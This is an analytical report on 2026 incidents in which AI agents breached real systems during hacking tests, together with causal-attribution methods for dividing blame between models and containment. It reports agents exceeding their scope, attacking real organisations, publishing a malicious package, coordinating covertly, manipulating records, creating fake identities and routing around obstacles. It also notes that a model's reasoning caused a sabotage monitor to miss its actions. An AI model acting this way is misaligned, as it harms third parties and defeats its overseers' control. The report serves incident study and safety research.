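Anthropic is most concerned about Mythos 5. When the model encountered PyPI's protection against automated registrations, it wrote that this smelled like the real internet. One action later, it wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be an attack and not okay, and then concluded with fair confidence that the internet was simulated. Anthropic showed each piece of output from the run separately to other copies of the model, which classified 79 percent of the pieces as signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly noted such signs in only about 1 percent of its actions.

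That gap overstates the bias, because the copies saw the evidence without the earlier context, including the statement that there was no internet access. A model that trusts its instructions should start out doubting that any internet it sees is real. Suppose it puts the chance at 1 percent, and each new sign is four times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. One sign raises the chance to about 4 percent, so dismissing it is reasonable. Five independent signs raise it to about 91 percent. Mythos 5 saw far more than five signs, but a good enough replica of the internet would have produced all of them, so they were not independent. Its conclusion that it was in a simulation was therefore poorly supported but not absurd.

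The charge of recklessness is stronger because it doesn't require the model to have thought that real harm was likely. In one follow-up exchange, Anthropic paused the run and asked Mythos 5 how likely its target was to be real, and it answered 5 percent. When Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2 percent and carried on. A human tester who saw a 5 percent chance of attacking a stranger ought to check with the client first, especially before publishing malware.

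Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It correctly identified the business as real but assumed that the organisers had included it in the exercise, and almost never questioned this. A list of permitted targets might have prevented its attack. Anthropic wrote in July that Claude probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet at all if the prompt had made the scope clear.

In July, the research model's decision to stop was Anthropic's best evidence that newer models behave better. Anthropic has since rerun the model from the point where it had recognised the company, and the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of attempts. This weakens the evidence, because the original outcome may have been lucky.

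Anthropic still believes that none of the four breaches would have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended. This is compatible with its criticism of the models, since a breach needed both an open connection and an agent willing to misuse it. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

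### The case for operational failure

Many security specialists think the developers neglected the basics. Aviv Nahum, chief executive of Above Security, told Axios that the incidents reflected "preventable security mistakes" and not "autonomous rebellion". Robert Costello of the Merlin Group told Axios he would expect leading AI companies to set the standard for designing systems on the assumption that people will make errors.

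In October, CSO Online made the same case in *AI agents aren't going rogue: frontier labs are skipping security basics*, which draws on conversations with about half a dozen security professionals. They concluded that the breakouts since July were not misalignment, according to *The Agents Didn't Go Rogue* (Hermes, 2026), an approving summary of the article on a blog apparently written by a bot.

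The specialists are right that the breaches in Irregular's tests were preventable, since cutting the internet connection would have stopped them whatever the models were inclined to do. But the models' behavior was also a necessary cause, even though the connection was easier to remove. The models stayed inside the simulation in the great majority of Irregular's runs, and if they had done so in every run, no one outside would have been harmed.

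The argument is also weaker outside a test. A developer can run a hacking exercise offline, but an agent that gathers public health statistics needs the internet. The operator can limit which sites it visits, or block uploads and logins, but within those limits the outcome depends on what the agent chooses to do.

How well monitoring works can also depend on the model's conduct. ITPro reports that monitoring and controls were lacking in all the documented cases. But when Anthropic used the Mythos 5 transcript to test a monitor meant to catch sabotage and unusually reckless actions, the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the figure rose to about 50 percent. A model's biased reasoning can evidently weaken a control that its operators rely on. Separate monitors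 that block actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably, though, so better operations could still have helped.

The Tech Trenches blogger gives an everyday example of the operational argument. A coding agent pushed changes to a shared repository without asking, and did it again after the blogger wrote a rule against it in capitals. The blogger takes the blame for giving the agent permission to push and relying on a written rule to stop it. Revoking the permission is the more dependable fix. But ignoring a clear instruction is also a fault in the agent, and a different model might have obeyed.

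### The dispute over "rogue"

Bernard Montel, a field chief technology officer at the security company Tenable, objects to calling AI agents “rogue”. In TechRadar's *Calling an AI agent “rogue” is a dangerous way of deflecting blame* (2026), he says the word makes poor engineering sound like an unpredictable act of rebellion and gives companies a scapegoat. He argues that models have no agency, malice or free will, and that an agent that behaves unpredictably is almost always doing what developers optimised it to do, in a way they did not anticipate.

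The warning is useful, since "rogue" can suggest that nobody could have foreseen or prevented what happened. But it doesn't describe what Anthropic did in July, when it blamed the test setup and promised to approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". An operational explanation can also deflect blame. It let Anthropic present the failure as a misunderstanding with a contractor and describe the behavior of its model, the product it sells, as arguably reasonable.

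Montel's account of optimisation also supports a different conclusion from his own. If an agent breaks into a company because its developer's training rewarded finishing tasks at any cost, the training helped cause the breach, and the developer would have to change it as well as the network permissions. Montel dismisses this part of the problem as "sci-fi debates about moral alignment", but how a model tends to behave under given conditions can be measured, and developers can change it.

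Some people go further than Montel and conclude that because agents have no intentions, nothing new has happened. Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, quotes a Bluesky user who said that the only intent comes from the prompt. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. An AI agent has no intentions.
2. Only something with intentions can go rogue.
3. The agent therefore did not go rogue.
4. What happened was therefore an ordinary security failure, with nothing new about it.

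The first three steps may be correct, depending on what "intentions" and "rogue" mean, but the fourth does not follow from them. The Morris worm had no intentions either, and it was new in 1988. Whether an agent's behaviour is new depends on what earlier software could do. By that standard, Mythos 5's search for a phone number is new, whatever was going on inside the model. Propensity doesn't require intentions either, since it is only how often a system behaves in a given way.

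Newton replies that developers can be responsible for their models without fully controlling them. He makes a similar point about the claim that agents merely imitate hacker stories in their training data. If that were true, it would explain where the behaviour came from but wouldn't make it less dangerous to the company under attack.

Conversely, showing that an agent did something unprecedented doesn't excuse the people who left it connected to the internet.

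### The case for the model as a cause

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who directs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, writes in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026) that AI developers had long expected an incident like the Hugging Face intrusion. She adds that the best scientists and engineers still don't know how to prevent one. She connects the incident to reward hacking, which she says AI agents strongly tend towards.

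Toner's view is too pessimistic about that particular breach, because OpenAI could have prevented it by cutting off the package server. Her view has held up better as a claim about the behaviour behind the breach. Anthropic's tests before release gave no warning of misconduct as severe as Mythos 5's, and the company later searched the model's training for a root cause but found no definite one. It did find that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning, so developers have some control. Toner's point also strengthens the operational case, because a company that has expected an escape for years has less excuse for relying on one weak barrier.

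Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, considers it far more severe than earlier misconduct. In a personal essay, she wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the attack felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She based this on how many agents took part, how well they cooperated, how ambitious their plans were and how they manipulated records. She expects that within about six months of her August essay, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company.

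Cotra knows the evidence better than almost anyone else outside OpenAI, but her estimate depends on an intuitive scale that others can't check. Her forecast is also about what agents could do, and she is less definite about whether they would do it. The Anthropic cases support her only in part. Claude attacked real organisations on its own initiative, but in each run a single agent pursued its assigned exercise, and Anthropic found no coordination or attempt to hide evidence. These cases therefore don't show that the most alarming features of the Hugging Face attack are common to other developers' models.

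### What each side stands to gain

Almost everyone quoted in favour of the operational explanation works for a company that sells security products or services, such as Tenable, Acalvio or Above Security. Axios noted that start-ups now specialise in securing the environments in which developers test AI. These companies benefit if customers believe that better controls are the answer, but they can also profit from emphasising what is new about AI attacks. Arctic Wolf, in ITWeb's *The trillion-dollar AI bet needs a security strategy*, calls the mechanics of the Hugging Face attack "stubbornly ordinary" but describes the agents' speed and persistence as new, which also gives customers a reason to buy monitoring.

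Irregular has more at stake than most. It raised $80 million in 2025 at a reported valuation of $450 million, and its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026). Irregular told Semafor that there was no "sandbox escape" (*Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers*, 2026), and no one has shown otherwise. But a company that sells realistic tests would rather be blamed for overlooking a domain name than for failing to contain a model, and its finding that the models did nothing notable is convenient for the clients who built them.

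Developers may gain from seeming to have built something powerful. Newton calls the idea that the Hugging Face attack was a marketing stunt ridiculous, because OpenAI lost control of its models, failed to notice for days and attracted the attention of law enforcement. He takes more seriously the suggestion that a company might present a security failure as proof of its models' power, but doubts that the benefit would outweigh the damage. His first argument refutes the claim that OpenAI staged the attack, but a company that loses a great deal from an incident can still try to recover some of it through how it describes what happened. OpenAI has since received subpoenas from several US states and paused training of its most capable models, so the incident was poor advertising overall.

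The people who emphasise the model's role have interests too. Toner was among the directors who voted to remove OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, and Cotra's field receives more attention when AI looks dangerous. Newton's fiancé works at Anthropic. Anthropic cites its breaches in support of a coordinated, verifiable slowdown in AI development, which could also protect its position as a leading developer.

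These interests are a reason to prefer evidence to opinion, and to give extra weight to admissions that are damaging to the speaker. Irregular admitted that its own staff had missed the real domain. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript and an assessment that made its models look worse, even though much of the press had already accepted its July explanation.

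## Methods for dividing an incident among its causes

The breaches in Irregular's tests required both an open internet connection and a model that would misuse it. Determining how much each contributed requires a method for dividing an outcome among its causes, and the available methods can give different answers from the same facts.

### The but-for test

A factor is a but-for cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. In *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), an employment discrimination case, the U.S. Supreme Court said the test is to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". The Court gave the example of a collision in which one driver ran a red light and the other failed to signal a turn, and each mistake can be a but-for cause.

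The malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published also needed both the open connection and the model's decision to upload it. Proving that either the weak barrier or the model's conduct was necessary therefore doesn't show that the other was unnecessary.

The but-for test can't rank these causes, and many others also meet it. For example, the free email service that PyPI had not blocked was probably a but-for cause too.

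The but-for test can also give the wrong answer when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) describes an arsonist who drops a match in a forest just as lightning strikes, when either would have burned the forest down. The forest would still have burned if only one of them had been removed, so neither is a but-for cause. The same problem arises when an agent escapes from a sandbox with two open exits. Closing one exit would not have held the agent, so neither open exit counts as a cause, and a developer could avoid blame for leaving one exit open by leaving a second one open too.

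In another of Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Her throw is plainly the cause, but without it, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later.

### Halpern and Pearl's definition

Halpern and Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causal reasoning, proposed a definition that handles both cases. An investigator first builds a causal model, which is a list of factors with a rule for how each depends on the others. For the sandbox, the rule could be that a breach happens if a capable model tries to get out and exit A or exit B is open. A factor then counts as a cause if it meets three conditions:

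1. The factor was present and the outcome happened.
2. There is some arrangement of the other factors under which the outcome depends on this one. Under that arrangement, the outcome must still happen with the factor present, even if the investigator holds any of the steps between them as they really were.
3. The cause contains nothing superfluous. Dropping a match while sneezing is not a cause of the fire if dropping the match is.

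To test whether exit A was a cause, the investigator imagines exit B closed. The breach then depends on A, so A is a cause. The same reasoning makes B a cause, so having made two mistakes no longer helps the developer.

The requirement about intermediate steps distinguishes Suzy from Billy. Suppose the agent left by exit A and never touched exit B. The investigator adds a factor to the causal model for whether the agent left through B, which it did not. If A is closed and that fact is held fixed, no breach happens, so B fails the second condition and did not cause this breach, although it was a hazard.

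This result depends on evidence about which exit the agent used. Halpern compares it to a shooting with two gunmen, where the side on which the bullet entered shows who fired the fatal shot. In an intrusion, network logs can show which exit the agent took. If the causal model includes only the fact that both exits were open, both count as causes.

A factor can be a cause only if it is a variable in the causal model. Nobody investigating an ordinary forest fire lists oxygen as a cause, because it is always there. Some security specialists likewise treat an agent's readiness to attack as a background condition that any competent operator should expect. An alignment researcher treats it as something that training could have changed. The specialists and the researcher may agree on every event and still disagree about the cause because they have built different causal models. Halpern considers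 exposing such disagreements an advantage of the approach.

In a later refinement, Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock counted only imagined situations at least as normal as what really happened. This fits a finding from psychology that people explaining an event prefer to imagine changing its exceptional features rather than its routine ones. What counts as exceptional depends on the comparison, though. Breaches were rare across Anthropic's tests, so an attack looks exceptional. But in most of the reruns that started after Opus 4.7 had found the real business, the model went back to the business's site. Compared with those reruns, the model's conduct was routine, and the open connection is the feature to change.

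Halpern admits that an investigator can rule out almost any cause by choosing a suitable ordering of what is normal. Agreed standards reduce that freedom. When a seat belt breaks in a violent crash, people blame the crash if the belt met the legal standard, but they can blame the belt if it didn't. A common standard for isolating hacking tests would help investigators in the same way.

Specialists also disagree about how to define a cause. Under the definition in the original paper, *Causes and Explanations*, a lit match is a cause of the fire whether one match is enough or two are needed. Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) changes the result when either factor alone is enough. *What caused what?* (2017), a rival account, gives different results in both kinds of case.

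| Definition | Both factors were needed | Either factor was enough |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Each is a cause | Neither is a cause |
| *Causes and Explanations* | Each is a cause | Each is a cause |
| *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* | Each is a cause | Only the pair is a cause, and each factor is part of it |
| *What caused what?* | Only the pair is a cause | One or the other is the cause, and nothing determines which |

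The case of a capable model behind a weak barrier belongs in the middle column. Under three of the definitions, the model and the barrier are separate causes. *What caused what?* treats their combination as the cause, so under its definition, the question of whether the model or the operations caused the incident has no correct answer.

### Degree of responsibility

All these definitions sort factors into causes and non-causes. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a score. A factor that is not a cause gets 0, and a cause gets

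1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other factors that would have to change before the outcome depended on this one. If a candidate wins a vote by 6 to 5, each supporter was decisive, so k is 0 and each scores 1. If the candidate wins by 11 to 0, five other supporters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each scores 1/6.

Take the sandbox again, with a capable model, both exits open, and agents leaving through each of them:

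- **The model:** Without it there is no breach, whatever the exits are like. Nothing else has to change, so k is 0 and the score is 1.
- **Exit A:** Closing it makes no difference while B is open. One other factor, B, has to change first, so k is 1 and the score is 1/2.
- **Exit B:** The same reasoning applies with A and B exchanged, so the score is 1/2.

The scores add up to 2, so they are not shares of a whole. They also don't show that the model mattered twice as much as the containment. If the investigator had listed "at least one exit open" as a single factor, that factor would have scored 1, the same as the model.

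Each exit's score falls as the number of exits rises. With ten open exits, each scores 1/10, although the sandbox is far worse. The score can therefore depend heavily on the count. OpenAI counted 14 valid tokens among the Hugging Face tokens its agents posted on 10 July, while the outside investigators counted two. If any valid token would have been enough for the next step and the agents used them all, each token scores 1/14 by OpenAI's count and 1/2 by the investigators', though nothing about any single token differs. Halpern calls the formula "admittedly a naive definition" and mentions 1/2ᵏ as an alternative, which gives each token 1/8,192 by OpenAI's count and still 1/2 by the investigators'.

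The score is more useful for checking a design before anything goes wrong. Chockler and Halpern point out that a component with a score of 1 for a good outcome is a single point of failure. If a firewall is the only thing containing an agent, it scores 1 for the containment. If two independent barriers can each contain the agent, each scores 1/2, and the agent stays contained if either one fails. OpenAI's redesign after July lowers the score in this way by using two layers of network isolation.

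### Why the score does not measure blame

Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions and alternative actions out of the degree of responsibility. The measure describes how the factors combine to cause an outcome, so an open exit gets the same score whether someone left it open by mistake, out of laziness or on purpose.

"Responsibility and Blame: A Structural-Model Approach" defines a separate degree of blame, which is the responsibility score a person should have expected before acting, given what they knew. In its example, a firing squad has ten marksmen. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

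The following invented numbers apply this to a sandbox. An engineer leaves exit A open. She puts the chance that no agent will try to leave at 70 percent. She thinks there is a 20 percent chance that an agent will try and find A the only way out, and a 10 percent chance that it will find B open as well. Her action's responsibility would be 0, 1 and 1/2 in these cases, so its degree of blame is

0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.25

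If agents had already escaped twice, and she should therefore have put the chances at 10, 60 and 30 percent, her degree of blame would rise to 0.75, even though the exits and the agent are the same. Similarly, the escapes in May and June affect what OpenAI should have expected when it decided to resume testing on 7 July, but not what caused the intrusion.

Even this number is not a moral or legal judgment. Chockler and Halpern say that judging an act morally also requires considering what else the person could have done, and courts apply their own rules.

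### Fault trees and the Shapley value

Safety engineers draw structures like the sandbox's as fault trees. A fault tree has the accident at the top, connected to the failures below it by AND gates, which need all their inputs, and OR gates, which need only one. The smallest combinations of failures that produce the accident are called minimal cut sets. The sandbox has two, the model with exit A and the model with exit B. Engineers can assign a probability to each failure and calculate the probability of the accident, as the US nuclear regulator's Reactor Safety Study did for power plants in 1975.

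Jackson and colleagues doubt that this approach transfers easily to AI, because it assumes that people can list in advance the ways a system may fail. Before May 2026, a fault tree for OpenAI's sandbox would probably not have included agents leaving each other notes on a package server. The method is easier to use after an incident, when the investigator at least knows one path that led to it.

With probabilities, one can also use the Shapley value to calculate shares that add up to the total. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953, and *Shapley Value* (Hart, 2008) describes it as a way of evaluating a player's prospects in a game with several players. In an incident, the players are the causes, and the total to divide is the probability of a breach. The numbers below are invented.

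| Factors present | Probability of a breach |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Capable model alone | 0.05 |
| Weak containment alone | 0.02 |
| Both | 0.60 |

The calculation adds the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one contributes:

1. If the model comes first, it raises the probability from 0 to 0.05. Weak containment then raises it to 0.60, which adds 0.55.
2. If weak containment comes first, it raises the probability from 0 to 0.02. The model then adds 0.58.
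3. The model's share is the average of 0.05 and 0.58, which is 0.315.
4. Containment's share is the average of 0.55 and 0.02, which is 0.285.

The shares add up to 0.60. The model acting alone accounts for only 0.05 of this, and the other factor alone for 0.02. The remaining 0.53, or 88 percent of the total, arises only when both are present. The formula's rules divide that amount evenly, adding 0.265 to each share. Investigators could therefore report that the model was 52.5 percent responsible, but most of that figure comes from the even split.

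Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, shows that the value follows from a short list of such rules, or axioms. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* gives a similar list. Applied to the example, they work as follows:

- **Additivity** lets the investigator divide the 0.05, the 0.02 and the 0.53 separately and add the results.
- **The null player axiom** gives nothing to a factor that never makes a difference. All of the 0.05 therefore goes to the model and all of the 0.02 to containment.
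- **Efficiency** requires the shares of the 0.53 to add up to 0.53.
- **Symmetry** requires equal shares for factors that play the same part. The 0.53 needs both factors and disappears without either, so each gets half.

No observation of the model or the sandbox could have changed that split. Other rules are possible, and *Wartość Shapleya*, Malawski's survey of the subject, includes weighted versions of the value. With the same four probabilities, an investigator who gave the model three times the weight of containment would raise the model's share to about 0.45 and lower containment's to about 0.15.

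The shares also depend on how finely the investigator divides the factors. Suppose that weak containment consisted of two faults, an open connection and a shared password, each harmless without the other. The 0.53 now depends on three factors, so each gets a third of it. The model's share falls to about 0.23 and containment's rises to about 0.37. The model no longer has the larger share, only because the investigator counted weak containment as two factors instead of one.

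The four probabilities are more useful than the shares for deciding what to fix. Repairing containment alone would cut the probability of a breach from 0.60 to 0.05, and replacing the model alone would cut it to 0.02. Either repair removes more than nine-tenths of the risk, so the choice should depend mainly on which is cheaper and more reliable. This comparison requires real values for the four probabilities, which only experiments can supply.

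### Three theories of accidents

The formulas divide an outcome among factors that someone has already listed. Theories of industrial accidents are more useful for identifying which factors to list.

James Reason, a British psychologist, pictured an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up across all of them. In *Human Error* (1990) he distinguished active failures, the mistakes people make just before an accident, from latent failures, which designers and managers create long before it. In the case of OpenAI's package server, the advice on 27 June that the run could continue was an active failure, and the credential that many containers shared was a latent one.

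Reason's Swiss cheese model depicts an accident as a chance alignment of holes in successive layers of defense. It fits AI agents poorly because they search for the holes. If three independent layers each fail one time in ten, a single random attempt gets through all three one time in 1,000, but 1,000 such attempts have a 63 percent chance of at least one success. Agents that tell each other about the holes they find should have a higher chance.

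Charles Perrow developed his theory of normal accidents after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that some accidents are unavoidable in systems with two properties. Their parts interact in ways that nobody planned or can easily see, and they are tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next too quickly for people to step in. The Hugging Face intrusion had the first property, since nobody had meant a package server to carry messages. But it was not tightly coupled, because OpenAI's staff had about two weeks between the alert of 27 June and the attack, and made several decisions in that time. This weakens the case for calling the intrusion a normal accident, as the Foundation for American Innovation does.

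Perrow distinguished such cases from accidents in which one part fails with predictable consequences. In terms of containment, the breaches in Irregular's tests are closer to the second kind, because a hacking agent with an open internet connection is an obvious danger.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects to explaining accidents as chains of failures, partly because investigators can start the chain wherever they like. Her model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control. People and machines at each level of a system are supposed to keep the level below within safe limits, using feedback. An accident means some control was inadequate, even if every component worked as its designers intended.

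An investigator using STAMP would note that on 27 June the on-call staff controlled the test and could have paused it. They also had feedback, because the alert had led them to the agents. Since they did not pause the test, the investigator would next ask what they believed about it and why continuing seemed safe to them. A rule might have made pausing difficult, or they might have believed that the sandbox still limited the harm. OpenAI has said that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know how significant the message board was. This suggests that the leaders lacked feedback, a problem that dismissing the on-call staff would not have fixed.

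STAMP doesn't assign shares or scores to causes. It is more useful than the formulas for deciding what to change in an organisation, but it can't show whether the model or the organisation contributed more.

### A framework for incidents involving AI agents

None of these theories was designed for language models. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt the approach that aviation investigators use for human error, and sort possible causes into three groups:

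- **System factors** stay the same wherever someone uses the agent. They include the training data and feedback, the training methods, the system prompt, and the scaffolding, which is another name for the harness.
- **Contextual factors** belong to a particular task. They include unclear or conflicting instructions, tools that give too much access, and malicious text in what the agent reads.
- **Cognitive errors** are faults in what the agent does with its inputs. It can fail to notice something, misunderstand it, choose badly or carry out its choice badly.

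Ezell and colleagues place the cognitive errors closest to the incident and treat them as results of the system and contextual factors. They use "cognitive" to describe patterns in behaviour, without assuming that an agent thinks like a person.

Sorting cognitive errors by type separates errors that "the model did it" lumps together. Claude Opus 4.7 made an error of understanding when it assumed a real business was part of the exercise. Many of OpenAI's agents made an error of decision-making when they attacked Hugging Face despite knowing it was off limits. Mythos 5 made both kinds of error.

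The framework from Ezell and colleagues does not cover operational failure. None of its three groups includes the people who watch an agent and respond to alerts, although the aviation scheme they cite has separate levels for supervision and for the organisation. The advice of 27 June therefore does not fit naturally into any of the groups. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that their list of factors is not exhaustive, and an investigator could use STAMP to analyse operational failures.

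The framework's other half is a list of records. Ezell and colleagues separate what every incident report should contain from what companies should keep for investigators who ask:

| Record | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | The parts that are not sensitive, or a redacted version | All inputs and outputs of the model and harness, including its written reasoning, with times |
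| The system | The exact version, public documentation and basic settings | Details of training, a log of changes, and a way to rerun the model |
| Tools | What each tool is and what it lets the agent do or reach | What the agent tried to do with it, how it got access, and any errors |

Investigators can use different records to test different explanations. A change log can show that the problem began with a new version of the model, while the record of what the agent read can reveal a prompt injection. The model's written reasoning can help with all three groups of factors, but Ezell and colleagues warn that it does not always reflect how the model reached its decision.

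Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. Security researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data, and Microsoft fixed the flaw. The public record is enough to identify the email as a contextual factor and the lack of effective filtering as a system factor. It is not enough to determine whether the model failed to distinguish the hidden text from a user's request, or distinguished them and followed the hidden text anyway. Better labelling of sources might help in the first case but not in the second.

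Records also have to be kept until someone investigates the incident. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic normally kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days, and for up to two years if it had detected a violation of its rules. Anthropic discovered the January breach by Claude Opus 4.6 about seven months later. It still had the transcript because the run was one of its own tests. Under the 30-day rule, it could already have deleted its records of a similar breach by a customer's agent.

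### What an investigator would ask

An investigator can use several of these methods on one incident. It makes sense to begin with the accident theories and the framework for agents, because investigators have to find a factor before a formula can give it a share. The methods lead to different questions about the Hugging Face intrusion.

| Method | Question | What the answer requires |
|---|---|---|
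| Reason's layers | Which defences had holes, and who had made each hole, and when? | Records of design decisions |
| Perrow's normal accidents | Which connections had nobody foreseen, and did people have time to act? | A map of the systems and a timeline |
| STAMP | Who could have paused the tests, what did they know, and why did continuing seem safe? | Interviews, alerts and internal messages |
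| Ezell and colleagues | Did the agents misunderstand their limits or ignore them? | Prompts, reasoning and logs |
| But-for test | Would the attack have happened if OpenAI had cut off Artifactory on 7 July? | A judgement, or a rerun without the server |
| Halpern and Pearl's definition | Which of the open routes did the agents actually use? | Network logs that the agents could not alter |
| Degree of responsibility | How many other routes would OpenAI have had to close before this one mattered? | A full list of working routes |
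| Shapley value | How often does a breach happen with each combination of factors? | Many runs of every combination |

The outside investigators could use the transcripts to address the question about the agents' understanding. The question from STAMP was outside their remit, and they could not measure the probabilities needed to calculate the Shapley value because they had no access to the main model.

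## Experiments that change one factor at a time

To work out how much of an incident is due to the model and how much to its containment, researchers would need to test every combination of the two, and nobody has published such tests. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI have each run smaller experiments, changing one thing about a model, its task or its surroundings and counting how often the model misbehaved.

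What such a count shows depends on which acts it includes. For a breach that nobody asked for,

chance of a breach = chance of an attempt × chance that an attempt succeeds

Propensity determines how often a model attempts a break-in, while capability and containment determine how often an attempt succeeds. Suppose one model attempts a break-in in 30 percent of runs and succeeds in a fifth of those attempts, while another attempts one in 6 percent of runs and always succeeds. Both breach in 6 percent of runs, so an experimenter who counts only breaches can't tell them apart. In practice the two rates also affect each other, because a model may not attempt a break-in that it predicts will fail.

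### One model in two settings

OpenAI found that a production harness and system prompt can cut attacks on infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold, compared with the light, generic system prompts it uses to test research models. It calls the experiments preliminary and reports the result without the baseline rate or the number of runs.

OpenAI's report describes the production harness as ChatGPT's in one place and as that of Codex, its coding agent, in another. There may have been two experiments, or one of the names may be a mistake. The difference matters because Codex lets a model run commands on a computer, much as an ExploitGym agent does. A hundredfold drop in Codex would therefore be good evidence that the model had become less inclined to attack, whereas in ChatGPT the model might just have had fewer tools to attack with.

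OpenAI also changed the harness and the prompt together. The Codex prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds, and that instruction alone might account for most of the drop. Running the product's prompt in the research harness, and the research prompt in the product's harness, would separate their effects. Whichever caused the drop, the result offers little reassurance about cases where people run a model in their own harness, as GTG-1002 did with Claude.

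OpenAI then ran an automatic reviewer on records of the July attack. In Codex's "auto-review" mode, another model reads any action that needs elevated permissions before the computer carries it out, and either blocks it or asks the user. In these preliminary tests, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every record. Anthropic ran a similar check on its own incidents. The classifiers that ship with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three main incidents, and those in Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked two of them.

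A rerun like this isolates the effect of monitoring well, since the model, the task and the network are the same as in the incident. But an agent in a record can't react to being blocked, and OpenAI's agents reacted to obstacles by looking for a way around them. Suppose an intrusion needs five dangerous actions and a reviewer has an independent 80 percent chance of catching each one. About one agent in 3,000 would get through. With 700 agents, the chance that at least one gets through is about 20 percent, even if each tries only once. Both companies also chose records they knew contained an attack, so the reruns don't show how often the same reviewers would interrupt harmless work.

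### Editing the record of an incident

Anthropic came closer to a true counterfactual by changing the evidence in front of a model partway through a real incident. It calls the method resampling:

1. Researchers cut the record of a run shortly before a harmful action.
2. They change one thing the model can see, for example by adding a sign that the internet is real.
3. The model continues from that point many times. If it takes several steps, another Claude model makes up the computers' replies.
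4. A grading model counts the continuations that include the harmful action, and the researchers compare that count with the count for the unedited record.

They applied this to Claude Mythos 5 just before it committed to uploading its malicious package. When they added signs of a real internet, such as genuine certificate details, the share of continuations in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11 percent to 88 percent. The model went ahead about 45 percent of the time with or without the signs. If it had attacked only because it thought nothing was real, adding the signs should have made the attacks rarer.

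No continuation uploaded the package by the original route when a blunter edit made a line in the computer's output state that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. However, 22 percent of continuations looked for a simulated way to upload it.

Anthropic also inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90 percent of continuations when the reminder came immediately before them, in 55 percent when one of its own turns came in between, and in 40 percent when three did. Without a reminder, it never stopped. The missing scope statement in Anthropic's prompts therefore probably contributed to the incident, but a single statement at the start might not have stayed effective over a run of nearly 1,900 actions. Claude Opus 4.7, which had assumed that a real business was part of its exercise, attacked much less often once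 the record contained clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

These reruns often start from records in which the model had already begun to misbehave, and it tends to continue what it has been doing. They are therefore better for comparing edits than for estimating how often a fresh run would go wrong.

### Several models in one test

Changing the model while keeping its surroundings fixed should reveal differences between models. AISI published such a comparison, "GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations", on 28 September 2026. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they already trust.

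AISI tested Astra before its release, with its cyber classifiers off and no connection to the real internet. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, the model received a summary of earlier failed attempts at its task and then proposed an attack on targets outside the exercise. It found a simulated software project, wrote malicious code for it and invented contributors. It used these fake identities to submit harmless changes to win the reviewer's trust, and then to argue for the malicious change.

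*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Astra completed an attack of this kind in 29.2 percent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 percent and GPT-5.5 in none. How easily chance could explain the gap between Astra and Sol depends on the number of runs. If each model had 48 runs, the percentages would correspond to 14 and 3 attacks, and chance alone would produce a gap this wide less than 1 percent of the time. If Astra had 24 runs and Sol had 16, they would correspond to 7 attacks and 1, and chance would produce such a gap about 10 percent of the time.

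A completed attack also takes skill, and Astra is far more skilled than Sol. Irregular found that success on the "Easy" challenges in its FrontierCyber suite rose from 14 percent with Sol to 63 percent with Astra. Astra also finished AISI's Zero Energy range in every completed run, while Sol finished it in none. If both models had attempted the supply-chain attack in 30 percent of runs, and Sol had failed in four attempts out of five, the results would have been almost the same as those observed. However, AISI says that Astra carried out a range of unsanctioned activities, including creating fake identities, at a higher rate than Sol, which suggests that it also made more attempts. Counting the runs that reached the first forbidden step would distinguish greater skill from more frequent attempts better than counting the runs that reached the last.

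Astra attacked most often, although it often asked for permission first, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval even after noting that the reply was probably automated. AISI then rewrote the prompt to limit the exercise to named local systems, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack. A useful further variation would be a reply that refused permission.

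Other tests rank the models differently.

| Test | What it counted | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
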